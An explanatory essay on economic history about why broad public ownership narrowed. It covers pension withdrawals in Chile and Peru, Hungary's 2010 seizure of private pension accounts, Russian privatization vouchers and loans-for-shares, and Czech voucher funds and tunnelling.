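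Peru's constitution describes social security funds as "intangible", meaning that the state must not use them for other purposes. The Constitutional Tribunal nevertheless upheld the 2021 law, reasoning that members owned the money and could put part of it to another use during the exceptional crisis of the pandemic. Personal ownership, which is meant to protect savings from politicians, helped to justify releasing them. The SBS argues that the exception ended when the government lifted the Covid emergency in 2022, but Congress approved two more withdrawals after that.

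Peru's 2024 pension reform banned further withdrawals, but the same Congress lifted the ban a year later (Manrique, 2026, *Noveno retiro de AFP podría enfrentar un obstáculo*). Sponsors of bills for a ninth withdrawal pointed to high living costs and poor investment returns, and argued that the money would help households without costing the state anything. Such proposals keep coming back partly because a legislator can offer voters several thousand soles each without raising taxes or finding room in the budget, while the cost of supporting poorer pensioners comes decades later.

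In November 2026 a bill to let each member withdraw up to S/22,000 was still in committee. *Noveno retiro de AFP sigue en comisión* (Grandez, 2026) reported that the bill's stated purpose was to help people protect and repair their homes against El Niño. The finance minister, Elmer Cuba, opposed a ninth withdrawal. El Men's *No quiere más retiros de AFPs* (2026) reported him as saying that no economic crisis justified it and that the members who still had savings were among the best-paid fifth of the workforce.

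### Hungary's takeover

Hungary introduced compulsory private accounts in 1998, alongside its state pension. Part of each worker's contribution went into the account instead of to the state, which had to borrow to keep paying existing pensioners. In April 2010, during the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. The new government needed to bring down a deficit that had broken European Union limits for years, and the private accounts held about 2.7 trillion forints, or 10% of GDP.

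In November the economy minister, György Matolcsy, announced that members would return to the state system. He presented this as protection for their pensions and said the state pension budget was short by HUF 900 billion, 30% of what it needed. According to XpatLoop's *Hungarian Gov’t Scraps 2nd Pension System Pillar* (2010), he planned to spend HUF 780 billion of the money on pensions over two years and use the rest to reduce debt.

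Parliament passed the law in December. It transferred every member who did not object by the end of January 2011. Anyone who objected would earn no further state pension, although their employer would still have to pay 24% of their wages into the state system, according to the Polish research institute OSW. The government also ran a media campaign warning that the mixed system might collapse. Refusing would have been very expensive for most workers, because a private account built from part of their contributions would have had to replace the whole state pension.

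About three million Hungarians had private pension accounts, and only 102,019 kept them, according to the pension administration in Gulf Times' *Hungarians ditch private pensions* (2011). The low number did not mean that people approved of the changes. OSW reported that about 70% of the public supported Fidesz, but only 37% viewed its pension changes favorably.

The state received HUF 2,945 billion. According to the Budapest Business Journal's *Government spent private pension funds on state debt*, the government used HUF 2,017 billion to reduce debt and HUF 459 billion for the budget. It kept HUF 264 billion in shares of companies it considered strategic and paid HUF 231 billion back to members, mainly for investment gains above inflation. Reducing the debt lowered the government's interest costs, which benefits future taxpayers. But the government also took on the pensions those accounts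 would have paid, and the official debt figure does not include that obligation. When Hungary went back to the International Monetary Fund for help later in 2011, a fund manager told the pensions magazine IPE that the money was already gone.

The courts gave members little protection. In November 2010, after the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay, parliament took away most of the court's power to review laws on taxes, contributions and the budget. One fund member took a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared it inadmissible in *E.B. v. Hungary (No. 2)* in 2013.

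### The case for withdrawals and the missing safeguards

In Chile and Peru, many members had good reasons to want their money. Chilean unemployment reached 13.1% in July 2020, and the first vote came before the government had expanded its aid to most households. People who expected a tiny pension gave up little by spending their savings on rent. Many Chileans also distrusted the fund managers, whom they blamed for high fees and low pensions, though an official commission had largely rejected those accusations.

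The main reply is that the state could have borrowed to help people, which would have cost less than emptying the accounts of those with the least. Global Americans' *Could two wrongs make a right?* also reported an international federation of pension fund managers' objection that each withdrawal leads voters and legislators to treat pensions as money for other needs. Although the federation's members earn fees on the savings, Peru's record supports their objection.

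Hardship explains the withdrawals only in part. Chile's pandemic aid eventually reached 14.1% of GDP, more than three times the average for emerging economies, and congress approved further withdrawals while that aid was growing. Fuentes and colleagues found that people who received unemployment benefits withdrew a larger share of their savings than similar people who did not, which may be because the benefits didn't cover all the needs of those who lost their jobs. The evidence that distrust drove withdrawals is also mixed. In regions where people thought better of the pension system, members withdrew more often but took a smaller share of their balances. The data on these opinions are regional averages from a 2015 survey, so they cannot show what any individual believed.

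Earlier aid might have prevented the first Chilean vote, when 13 government deputies sided with the opposition. It would probably have done less to stop the later ones, once voters knew that congress could open the accounts. A minimum balance would have limited the damage more reliably. Chile set a minimum withdrawal but no minimum balance. Singapore requires members to leave a set sum in their accounts even after 55.

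Villatoro, who co-wrote the Chilean study, has suggested creating separate emergency savings accounts or letting people withdraw part of their pension balance under repayment rules. Either would give households in trouble a source of money before they asked congress for the rest. These safeguards would not have helped Hungarians, because their government wanted the money for itself. Protecting the accounts in the constitution would not have stopped it either, because it had the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution.

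## How Russia's vouchers ended in concentrated ownership

Between 1992 and 1994, the Russian government offered every citizen a privatization voucher to exchange for shares in state companies or sell for cash the same day. Russians needed only a buyer to sell their vouchers, whereas Chileans and Peruvians needed a vote in congress before they could empty their pension accounts. By 2003, 22 business groups controlled about two-fifths of the sales and jobs in a sample of Russia's largest firms.

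### How the state divided the shares

President Boris Yeltsin presented the vouchers in August 1992, saying that Russia needed millions of owners rather than a handful of millionaires. Anatoly Chubais, who headed the privatization agency, predicted that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, three economists who helped design the program, wanted above all to get companies away from politicians. In *Privatizing Russia* (1993), they argued that politicians paid state firms subsidies to employ people they did not need, and that an owner who kept the profits would demand larger subsidies to do the same. This reasoning required private owners but not a large number of them. They welcomed free trade in vouchers because it let wealthy investors collect enough of them to buy large blocks of shares and put pressure on managers.

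The state first turned each large or medium-sized firm into a joint-stock company and held all its shares. The firm's insiders (its managers and workers) then chose one of three ways to buy shares on special terms. The last column covers the 6,477 companies registered by July 1993.

| Option | What the insiders received | Share of firms choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers got 25% of the shares free, without votes. Top managers could buy 5% at a nominal price. Both could later buy another 10% at a discount. | 21.0% |
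| 2 | Managers and workers could together buy 51%, with votes, at 1.7 times the book value of July 1992, and later another 5% cheaply. | 77.8% |
| 3 | Managers could buy up to 40% very cheaply if they promised to keep the firm out of bankruptcy. | 1.3% |

Most firms chose the second option, usually on the grounds that outsiders might otherwise take control. The price was also very low, because it was based on accounts from July 1992 and consumer prices were rising by around 20% a month.

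The voucher auction usually came after the insiders had bought their shares. An average firm had 1,300 employees and about 50,000 shares. It auctioned about 11,000 shares, or 22%, for 5,300 vouchers, so each voucher bought about two shares. A government property fund kept the remaining shares to sell later. In some of these later sales, buyers promised to invest in the firm instead of paying cash, and the shares often went to managers, their relatives and their friends.

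In *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (The Moscow Times, 2010), one of the government's foreign advisers totaled the results for 16,000 large companies. Managers got about a fifth of the shares, other employees about 40%, and voucher bidders 22%. The vouchers were the only part of the program open to everyone. Because the program excluded health and education, nurses and teachers could not buy shares in their workplaces and received only the voucher.

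### What one voucher was worth

Citizens collected their vouchers from local savings banks for a fee of 25 rubles, or about 5 cents. By the end of January 1993, almost 97% of the vouchers had reached their owners. Each had a face value of 10,000 rubles, about $20 at the same exchange rate, but its market price depended on politics. The price collapsed in December 1992 when the reformist acting prime minister, Yegor Gaidar, lost his post. It doubled after Yeltsin won a referendum in April 1993 and doubled again after he dissolved parliament that autumn.

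The auction results that Boycko and colleagues collected make it possible to compare what a holder could get for the same piece of paper.

| What the holder did with the voucher | What the holder received |
|---|---|
| Sold it in April 1993 | About $4.50 |
| Sold it in June 1993 | About $8.50 |
| Sold it in early November 1993 | 27,000 rubles, or more than $20 |
| Bid in an average auction in June 1993 | 1.7 shares, worth about $8.50 |
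| Bought shares in their own firm under option 2 | Up to 5.9 shares, worth about $29 at the June auction price |
| Placed it in an investment fund | Shares in the fund |

The figure for a worker's own firm assumes that the firm accepted the voucher at face value and that its shares were worth as much as the average firm's at auction. On those assumptions, a voucher was worth more than three times as much to a factory worker as to a teacher.

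Selling early was often sensible. Prices had risen about 26-fold in 1992, and by mid-1993 the average manufacturing wage was about 60,000 rubles a month, so 10,000 rubles was about five days' pay. Most people had never owned a share and could not tell which companies would survive. Traders on the largest exchange in Moscow bought and sold 60,000 to 100,000 vouchers a day.

By mid-1993 about 550 investment funds had collected 25 million vouchers, a sixth of the total, from 12 million people. They had invested only about a third of these in companies. Many also traded vouchers for profit, buying them in one region and selling them in another. Many funds later failed, and some organizers disappeared with what they had collected.

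Even honest fund managers could do little with the shares they bought. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 funds that held shares in about 5,000 privatized companies. They found that insiders dominated these companies, so the funds had relatively little influence on how the companies were run. The Czech Republic and Poland gave funds a much larger role.

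Patient investors could do very well if nobody cheated them. Treisman (2010) calculates in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* that $10 invested in the Russian stock market index in November 1995 would have grown to about $350 by May 2008. But the gain on a single voucher would still have been far too small to make its holder a significant owner of Russian industry.

### All of Russian industry for $5 billion

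Buyers in the voucher auctions paid remarkably little for Russian industry. By the end of June 1993, they had spent about 15 million vouchers, worth at most $10 each, or $150 million in all. This bought them about a fifth of the shares in companies that made up about 15% of industry. At $150 million for 3% of industry, the whole was worth about $5 billion, or $33 per person if divided equally among 150 million people. Boycko and colleagues note that other methods give up to $10 billion, which is still only about the value of one large American company.

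The sample did not include the most valuable oil and gas companies, so the estimate is probably too low. But individual manufacturers were also priced strikingly low. The auction of the truck maker ZIL, which had 103,000 employees and a good deal of Moscow real estate, implied a value of $16 million. The implied value of Uralmash, a heavy machinery maker with 34,000 employees, was $4 million, less than that of a Moscow chocolate factory with 1,500.

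American manufacturers were worth about $100,000 per employee and Russian ones about $100. Old equipment explains only part of this thousandfold gap, since Russian wages were about a tenth of Western wages. Boycko and colleagues also doubted that buyers lacked money, since perhaps $15 billion had left Russia in 1992 and foreigners were free to bid.

They concluded that investors expected workers, the government and managers to take almost all the profits. Workers would take them as wages and benefits, the government would take them through taxes and regulation, and managers would sell the company's assets to businesses of their own. They estimated that these groups would take about 99% of the value that should have belonged to shareholders. If so, citizens who sold their vouchers for a few dollars were acting reasonably, because a share was worth little to anyone who could not influence the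 company.

### How managers gained control

The vouchers expired in mid-1994. By then the auctions had privatized more than 12,000 medium and large companies, according to *Praise for the Voucher* in The Moscow Times. In their later book *Privatizing Russia*, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny counted 40 million Russians who owned company shares, only about a quarter of the people who could have collected a voucher.

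Insiders owned most of the shares. In 1993 Joseph Blasi, an American adviser to the privatization agency, and Katharina Pistor, a legal scholar, asked managers at 55 firms who owned the shares. Insiders held an average of 70% in Blasi's sample and 61% in Pistor's, which covered larger firms. Managers alone held 17% in Blasi's sample, up from the 5% to 10% they had usually received in the subsidized sales. They had bought the rest from workers and at the auctions, sometimes with loans from the company.

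Workers' ownership began to shrink almost at once. NCEO (1995), an American center that studies employee ownership, reported Blasi's estimate that employees, including managers, had initially held a majority in about two-thirds of large firms. That proportion had fallen to between 55% and 60% by June 1995, and Blasi expected it to fall eventually to 10% or 20%. He also said that managers' initial stakes had rarely exceeded 10%, lower than his first survey had found, so the early figures on managers are rough. *Kremlin Capitalism*, which he later wrote with Maya Kroumova and Douglas Kruse, draws on hundreds of interviews with company managers and finds that Russia privatized largely through employee ownership, according to NCEO's *New Book on Employee Ownership in Russia* (1996).

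Managers could control a company without owning most of its shares. Some persuaded workers to sign over their votes through trust arrangements, and others threatened to dismiss anyone who voted for an outsider. A worker with a tiny stake had much more to lose from being fired than from the company being badly run. Filatotchev, Wright and Bleaney (1999), in *Privatization, insider control and managerial entrenchment in Russia*, found in a survey that managers kept buying shares both for profit and to keep outsiders from gaining control. Bim, in *Ownership, Control Over the Enterprises and Strategies of Stockholders*, also described a steady separation of managers' shares from those of other employees.

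Managers used cruder methods against outside shareholders. Boycko and colleagues reported that managers rigged votes, physically threatened challengers at shareholder meetings and refused to record share purchases in the company's register. Some illegally replaced the rule of one vote per share with one vote per shareholder, which made a large block of shares nearly useless.

A controlling owner could also dilute the other shareholders by issuing new shares to friendly buyers. If an outsider holds 12 of a company's 100 shares and the company sells 200 new ones cheaply to an ally of its director, the outsider's stake falls from 12% to 4%. The oil company Yukos used various tricks to reduce the stake of Kenneth Dart, an investor who held about 12% of three of its subsidiaries. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled Yukos, accused Dart of obstructing the company's reorganization to get a high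 price for his shares. Dart, unlike a pensioner with two shares, was rich enough to fight, and Yukos eventually settled with him.

Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000) concluded in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* that rapid mass privatization invites managers and controlling shareholders to enrich themselves at the company's expense unless a country already has institutions that can stop them. Their judgment carries some weight because they had supported rapid privatization and expected it to revive the economy.

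### The loans-for-shares auctions

In 1995 the government was desperate for cash. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatization that year but had raised only $36 million by September, and parliament had banned the sale of stakes in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed a way around the ban. Businessmen would lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as collateral. If the government had not repaid them by September 1996, they could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit.

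The lenders lent the government about $800 million against stakes in 12 companies. The government never repaid them, and they sold the shares, usually to themselves. At Surgutneftegaz, an oil company, the auction for the right to lend took place in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won. At other auctions, the organizers disqualified some bidders, who then opened their envelopes and showed offers tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars higher than the winner's.

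Treisman compared what the state received for five of the stakes with their value on the stock market in October 1995.

| Company | Stake | State received, $ million | Market value, $ million | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | 230 | 264 | 13% |
| Sibneft | 51% | 107 | 128 | 16% |
| Yukos | 45% | 160 | 291 | 45% |
| Surgutneftegaz | 40% | 88 | 288 | 69% |
| LUKoil | 5% | 41 | 383 | 89% |

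The buyer of the Surgutneftegaz stake also had to pay $227 million of the company's overdue taxes. The state received $130 million for a 51% stake in another oil company, Sidanko, but Treisman found no market price to compare that with.

Treisman agrees that the sales looked corrupt but argues that they mattered much less than most people believe. The stakes together were worth 8% to 10% of a very small stock market. The largest discounts went to the Soviet-era managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, who gained about $542 million, compared with $185 million for the newcomers who bought into Yukos, Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel. Governments elsewhere have also sold shares in state companies at an average discount of about 34%. Of the 87 Russian billionaires on the 2008 *Forbes* list, only eight had taken part in the sales.

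However, his measure of the discount is questionable. Share prices in 1995 reflected what a small holding was worth to an outsider who expected the people in control to take most of the profits. A businessman with 45% of Yukos or 51% of Sibneft could expect to become one of those people, so the same shares were worth more to him. The rejected bids suggest that some rivals also thought such large stakes were worth more.

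Treisman replies that the buyers took enormous risks. The Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, was the favorite to win the 1996 presidential election and would probably have canceled the sales without compensation. The companies were deep in debt, and the investor George Soros reportedly told an associate of Boris Berezovsky, who was trying to buy Sibneft, that the shares were worth nothing. These risks help explain why few people wanted to bid, but not why the organizers turned away those who did.

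### Who owned industry in 2003

The best measure of the eventual concentration comes from *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005), which used data from a World Bank project on about 1,700 large firms in 45 sectors. In the summer of 2003, economists and business journalists asked investment banks, consultants and other informed people who controlled each firm. They traced ownership through more than 500 intermediate owners to 627 ultimate owners or groups, including governments and foreign companies.

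Guriev and Rachinsky then credited each owner with a share of every firm's sales and jobs equal to the owner's stake. A group that owned 60% of a firm was credited with 60% of its sales, even though it probably controlled all of them. By this cautious method, the 22 largest private Russian groups had 39% of the sales and 42% of the jobs in the sample. Counting firms in full when a group held a majority raises the figures to 43% and 47%.

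These groups were strongest in natural resources and heavy industry. They accounted for 72% of sales in oil, 80% in aluminum and 92% in most other nonferrous metals, but only 1% in natural gas, where the state controlled Gazprom. The ten largest owners held 60.2% of the value of the Russian stock market. In the large countries of continental Europe, the ten richest families held less than 30%.

The sample leaves out small firms and many service businesses, so the results do not apply to the whole economy. In *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, Braguinsky also points out that the study covers only 22 groups, mostly at a single point in time. It cannot show when each group acquired its companies or how many had started out with broad ownership.

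Concentration may have made some companies more productive. Guriev and Rachinsky estimate that in 2002 productivity grew about 8% faster in firms controlled by the 22 groups than in firms with other private Russian owners, after adjusting for industry and region. They found no significant difference in earlier years. Treisman calculates that from 1999 to 2003 oil output rose by 62% at the companies the newcomers had bought through loans for shares, compared with 15% at three state-owned companies. Ordinary Russians gained from this growth through jobs and taxes, but those who had sold their vouchers had no claim on the profits.

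### Why ownership narrowed

Many Russians blame concentrated ownership on the vouchers themselves, which poor people sold cheaply during very high inflation. Free trade in vouchers did help some investors build large stakes. Seven investors with business ties to one another bought 28% of ZIL when 30% was on offer. Kakha Bendukidze, an entrepreneur new to the industry, bought control of Uralmash with vouchers he had collected in bulk.

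Voucher bidders got only about 22% of the shares in large companies, so insiders and the state would still have owned most of Russian industry even if every citizen had refused to sell. A lock-up like the one that discouraged sales of Singapore Telecom shares would have slowed the sales, but it might also have left citizens holding shares in companies whose managers were stripping the assets. Singapore Telecom, by contrast, paid dividends and remained under state control.

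The privileges given to insiders explain more, because they determined who owned most of the shares before the public could bid. *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes* (Fox and Heller, 2000) traces the later abuses partly to this allocation and partly to the firms' poorly drawn boundaries. *Evolution of Corporate Control Models in the Russian Companies* (Dolgopyatova, 2005) likewise describes the bargain between the government and employees as the starting point for the later redistribution of property. The bargain still left millions of workers with shares, so something else must explain why they did not keep them.

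Weak courts and other weak legal protections explain much of that gap. Where managers could ignore shareholders' votes, withhold dividends and issue new shares to their friends, a small holding was worth more to someone trying to gain control than to a worker, so workers had good reason to sell even when they didn't urgently need money. This also fits the very low auction prices of 1993, two years before the loans-for-shares scheme began.

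Loans for shares was probably not the main cause of concentrated ownership, since ownership had become concentrated almost everywhere, including in companies outside the scheme and in firms too small to attract Moscow bankers. In Guriev and Rachinsky's data, when one of the 22 groups was a firm's largest owner, it held an average of 79% of the firm. When the largest owner was a private Russian from outside those groups, the average was 74%. Loans for shares created or enlarged some of the biggest fortunes, notably those of Khodorkovsky, Potanin and Roman Abramovich, but most of the 22 groups had risen in other ways.

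Insider privileges and weak legal protection therefore seem to have mattered most, while inflation made people sell sooner and for less. The two main causes are hard to separate because nearly every large Russian firm experienced both.

### Whether a slower plan was possible

The program's architects argue they had no better option. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) maintain that politics largely dictates the design of mass privatization. In 1992 managers and workers already controlled most Russian firms in practice, and their lobbies controlled parliament. Some groups wanted to give workers everything. The reformers offered workers a large share to win their support against managers who opposed privatization altogether. They did not force large outside shareholders on managers, because they expected managers to block any plan that did.

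The architects also feared that delay would end the program. The adviser writing in The Moscow Times recalled pushing for vouchers to get privatization moving before opponents could organize and managers could ruin their companies. Managers were already moving assets into their own businesses, so waiting for better courts would also have done harm.

The program was popular at first. In 1993 more than 60% of Russians supported privatization and fewer than 20% opposed it, according to the privatization agency's polls. A song called "Wow! Wow! Voucher!" reached number five in the charts. Boycko and colleagues found that regions where the state had sold more companies gave Yeltsin more support in the April referendum, after allowing for income and urbanization. They acknowledged that people in those regions might already have been keener on reform.

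This is a reasonable defense of giving insiders a large share in 1992, although it comes from people judging their own work, and nobody can test what a slower program would have achieved. It is less convincing for 1996. Yeltsin had already been re-elected when the government let the lenders sell the collateral, and Treisman calculates that the government could have earned more by repaying the $800 million and selling the shares to the highest bidder. He guesses that officials were too preoccupied with Yeltsin's failing health to fight the lenders.

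The defense also concerns how to get companies out of state control. The architects hoped that the new shareholders would become a political force against government interference, much as Jay Hammond expected Alaskans to defend their fund. But people who sold their vouchers for a few dollars no longer had a stake to protect.

### Seizures since 2022

By 2003 public opinion had turned against privatization. In a July poll cited by Guriev and Rachinsky, 77% of Russians wanted the government to reconsider the results of privatization in full or in part, and 88% thought that all large fortunes were illegally acquired. The police arrested Khodorkovsky that October. The government then broke up Yukos with enormous tax claims, and state-owned Rosneft acquired most of the company.

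Seizures became far more common after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Prosecutors have asked courts to take companies from their owners, citing corruption, foreign control of strategic businesses and flaws in privatizations three decades earlier. In February 2024 a court ordered that the Chelyabinsk Electrometallurgical Plant, a large ferroalloy producer, be transferred to the state. Prosecutors argued that regional officials had privatized it in the 1990s without the federal government's consent.

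In October 2024 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that ordinary time limits do not apply to claims for property acquired through corruption. The following summer, courts ordered the seizure of Moscow's Domodedovo airport and of Yuzhuralzoloto, one of the country's largest gold producers. By mid-2025, according to the Moscow law firm NSP, the state had taken assets worth 3.9 trillion rubles, or about $50 billion, in three years. That total includes the property of foreign companies.

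The government has kept some of these businesses and resold others to new private owners. It sold Rolf, a car dealership seized in early 2024, to the boxing official Umar Kremlev. In January 2026 it sold Domodedovo to a company linked to the rival airport Sheremetyevo for about half the original asking price, and the public received no shares in either business.

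## How vouchers were pooled in investment funds in the Czech Republic and Poland

Czechs, unlike Russians, could not legally sell their vouchers for cash, and a company's managers and workers had no right to buy shares before the public. Most Czechs still gave up direct ownership at the start by placing their vouchers with private investment funds they knew little about. In Poland, the government created the funds itself and offered every adult an equal stake in all of them. In both countries, large investors gradually replaced small ones.

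### Booklets, points and bidding rounds

Czechoslovakia held its first wave of voucher privatization in 1992, just before the country split. For 1,000 crowns, about a week's wages, any adult citizen could buy a booklet of 1,000 points to bid for shares. According to Svejnar and Singer's *Using vouchers to privatize an economy* (1994), 8.57 million people bought one. The shares on offer had a book value of 300 billion crowns, or 35,000 crowns per booklet. The Czech Republic held a second wave in 1994. More than six million people took part, and the shares on offer had a book value of about 25,000 crowns per booklet.

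The government set the price of each share in points, and investors decided how many shares to bid for. In the first round of 1992, three shares in any company cost 100 points, so a full booklet could buy 30 shares. *The Two Waves of Voucher Privatization in the Czech Republic* (Hanousek and Kroch, 1995) explains how the outcome of the bids depended on how far demand exceeded supply. The table applies these rules to an imaginary company offering 10,000 shares.

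| Individuals bid for | Funds bid for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5,000 | All bidders get their shares. The other 3,000 go into the next round, usually at a lower price. |
| 3,000 | 8,000 | Individuals get all 3,000. Funds get 7,000, or 87.5% of their bids. |
| 6,000 | 10,000 | Nobody gets any shares. Bidders get their points back, and the price rises. |

The second outcome was possible only if demand exceeded supply by less than 25% and each fund could receive at least 80% of its bid. In the third case, investors had bid about 533,000 points. Officials assumed that investors would spend the same number of points on a company whatever its price, so they would raise the price by 60%, from 33.3 points to 53.3, to cut demand to 10,000 shares.

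In practice, investors switched between companies, and officials often relied on intuition. Before the third round, officials cut the price of the least popular shares to about one point. Many large companies then attracted too many bids, and few shares changed hands. Even so, investors had bought almost 93% of the shares by the end of the fifth round.

In the first wave, individuals who bid for themselves spent an average of 28.5 points per share on Czech companies, while funds spent 41.3. A booklet was therefore enough for about 35 shares directly or 24 through a fund. The funds may have known which companies were worth more, so they did not necessarily get a worse deal. Hanousek and Kroch also suspected that the funds were spending extra points to gain influence over particular companies.

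### The promise of a tenfold return

By the end of 1991, when registration was originally due to close, fewer than a million people had registered for a voucher booklet. Then Viktor Kožený, an émigré who had returned in 1990, began advertising his Harvard funds, which had no connection with the university. He promised investors ten times what they had paid for their booklets. Other funds made similar offers to buy back shares at a guaranteed price, and by late February 1992 more than eight million people had registered, according to Kyn's *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds* (1992).

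The promise of ten times the price of a booklet was less generous than it sounded, because 10,000 crowns was less than a third of the average book value of the shares behind each booklet. If a fund's companies were worth half their book value, it could pay everyone and still make a profit. More than 800,000 people gave Kožený their vouchers, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996), and nearly 300,000 collected the promised payment in 1993.

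Kyn blamed the ban on trading vouchers for the slow start. In late 1991 one organization was buying booklets for 350 crowns, mainly from Roma, and he argued that a legal market would have shown the sellers they could get far more. Russia's experience only partly supports his argument, since many Russians sold their vouchers cheaply even though the vouchers had a public market price.

Czech and Slovak investors placed 72% of first-wave voucher points with funds, and Czechs placed 63.5% of second-wave points with them, according to Šuterová's *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (2020). More than 400 funds took part in the first wave, but ten management companies received 67% of the points placed with funds, so they controlled about 48% of all points before bidding began.

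### Banks as lenders and owners

Harvard was the second-largest fund group in the first wave. *Investment Privatization Funds, Banks and Corporate Governance* (Fitzsimmons 2002) reports that three large banks and an insurance company sponsored the other four groups in the top five, and that bank-affiliated funds received about 40% of all points. The citizens who contributed vouchers usually owned the fund itself. *Voucher funds in transitional economies* explains that a separate management company ran the fund under contract, and that the sponsor usually owned this company.

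The state still controlled the largest banks, so it could influence officially privatized companies through shares held by funds that the banks' management companies ran. In *State Ownership and Control in the Czech Republic*, Kočenda and Hanousek (2009) compare the state's potential control between 1995 and 2005 to a corporate pyramid. In the Euromoney article *Czech Republic*, Bream concluded that voucher privatization had left the old managers in charge of companies that the state still indirectly owned.

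A bank that was both lender and owner had conflicting interests. If a company could not repay a loan, an independent lender would normally stop lending and demand repayment. But doing so might bankrupt the company and make the shares held by the bank's fund worthless. A Prague broker also told IR Impact that companies felt pressure to borrow from the banks instead of raising money on the stock market.

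Fitzsimmons nevertheless concludes that the banks' influence on these companies was positive on the whole, mainly because they could provide credit when it was very scarce. But Cull, Matesova and Shirley (2001), in *Ownership structure and the temptation to loot*, found evidence that some privatized Czech firms had borrowed heavily with no intention of repaying, and that those in control had used the money for private purposes. The larger firms had easier access to loans from state-controlled banks, which had little reason to make them repay. If this is right, scattered ownership was only part of the problem, and replacing the voucher holders with one large owner would not have stopped the looting while the banks kept lending.

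### How tunnelling worked

Czechs came to call such abuses tunnelling, as if someone had dug a tunnel under a company and carried off its assets. The people who control a company or fund move value out of it at the expense of its other owners, often while complying with the letter of the law. They might sell a building at a low price to a business they own, or buy supplies from that business at inflated prices.

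The rules for funds made this tempting because managers gained little from raising a company's value. A fund could own no more than 20% of a company, and its management company could charge no more than 2% of the fund's value a year. If the managers raised a factory's value by 100 million crowns, a fund with 20% of the shares would gain 20 million, which would add at most 400,000 crowns to the management company's yearly fee.

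If the fund's managers instead persuaded the factory to sell them a 100-million-crown building for half its value, they would gain 50 million. The fund's investors would lose 10 million and the factory's other shareholders 40 million, while the managers' fee would fall by only 200,000 crowns a year. The government intended the 20% limit to protect small shareholders, but it also meant that at least 80% of any improvement went to shareholders other than the fund.

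The best-documented case involves the Harvard funds, which had become holding companies by June 1996. That month they exchanged their share portfolios for half of Daventree, a company that Kožený and the American businessman Michael Dingman's investment group had set up in Cyprus. Dingman's group held the other half. The Harvard companies later merged with an industrial firm to form Harvardský průmyslový holding, whose shareholders voted in 1997 to liquidate it. Another of Kožený's companies later bought its assets, which had a book value of 19.9 billion crowns, for about 10.6 billion.

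In 2010 a Prague court convicted Kožený of fraud in his absence and sentenced him to ten years in prison. It found that he had looted the funds through shell companies in Cyprus. The court also ordered him to pay the holding company 8.29 billion crowns, about $410 million, as the New York judge Tom (2014) recounts in *Harvardsky Prumyslovy Holding, AS*. The company had about 250,000 shareholders, so the award came to roughly 33,000 crowns each, close to the book value behind an average first-wave booklet.

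Kožený was living in the Bahamas, which refused to extradite him. The holding company made a claim on a New York account containing the proceeds of a house in Aspen, Colorado, that it said he had bought with embezzled money. In 2014 the New York court froze the account and allowed the claim to proceed, but the company was still trying to enforce the Czech judgment there in 2024. The investors who had cashed in their shares in 1993 did much better than those who had kept them longer.

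The worst abuses came after the voucher auctions. Hanousek and Kroch had written in 1995 that the openness of the voucher scheme prevented anyone from making windfall gains at the public's expense, which was a fair description of the auctions.

### How common it was

Šuterová concludes that tunnelling was the exception among the Czech funds, although many Czechs believe that nearly all of them were tunnelled. She used daily share prices from 1993 to 1999 to compare the returns of 149 funds, 27 of which were linked to fraud, with those of the Prague stock market. Most funds moved with the market, as an honest portfolio of Czech shares would.

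Her test can detect a manager who stole from a fund, but is much less able to detect theft from the companies the fund owned. If insiders were stripping many companies at once, the whole market would fall, and a fund that fell with it would look normal. Her sample also leaves out funds that never traded publicly. Even so, 27 of the 149 funds (18%) were suspect, which is a large share for people who had chosen a fund from an advertisement. Her evidence does show that many managers had the opportunity to steal from their investors and apparently did not.

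Czech investors had little protection in these years. The country had no independent securities commission until April 1998, about five years after people received their first shares. Parliament also tightened the law on funds that year. Šuterová found that the prices of most funds in her sample then became less volatile and their returns improved relative to the market, perhaps because investors trusted them more. The two C.S. funds, the most notorious of the group, did worse. The overall improvement suggests that earlier supervision would have helped, though many of the assets had already changed hands by 1998.

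### From six million owners to a few

The program ended with about six million shareholders and nearly a third of Czech industry in private hands, according to The Moscow Times' *Share Program Ends*. The program's chief architect, Dušan Tříska, said it had given people an equal share of state property and "a crash course in capitalism". Small shareholders had little power over managers. A period of buying and selling soon followed, which Radio Prague's *Business News* (2003) called an unofficial third round.

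Ownership had begun to concentrate before the second wave of Czech voucher privatization was over. From late 1992 to mid-1994, the largest funds sold small stakes and built up others to the 20% limit. In 1995 and 1996, several became holding companies, which the limit did not cover. *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance*, a study of voucher-privatized firms from 1996 to 1999, found that ownership was already highly concentrated in 1996 and grew steadily more concentrated. The largest shareholder usually had the decisive say, and industrial companies increased their holdings the most.

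Concentrated ownership may have improved the companies' performance, since an owner with a large stake gains more from supervising managers. In *Ownership Concentration and Corporate Performance in the Czech Republic*, Claessens and Djankov (1999) studied 706 firms from 1992 to 1997 and found higher profits and labor productivity where ownership was more concentrated. This link weakened when they accounted for the type of owner and the possibility that investors had bought larger stakes in firms that were already doing well.

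Later research suggests that the owner's identity mattered too. Kočenda and Svejnar's *Ownership and Firm Performance after Large-Scale Privatization* covered nearly all medium and large privatized firms. Those with concentrated foreign ownership did better than state-owned firms and increased both sales and profits. Firms with private Czech owners did no better than state-owned firms, and cut sales and labor costs without raising profits. But Kočenda's *Performance of Czech Voucher-Privatized Firms* (2003) found only a limited effect from foreign owners and no clear effect from changes in ownership, so the benefits of concentration are still uncertain.

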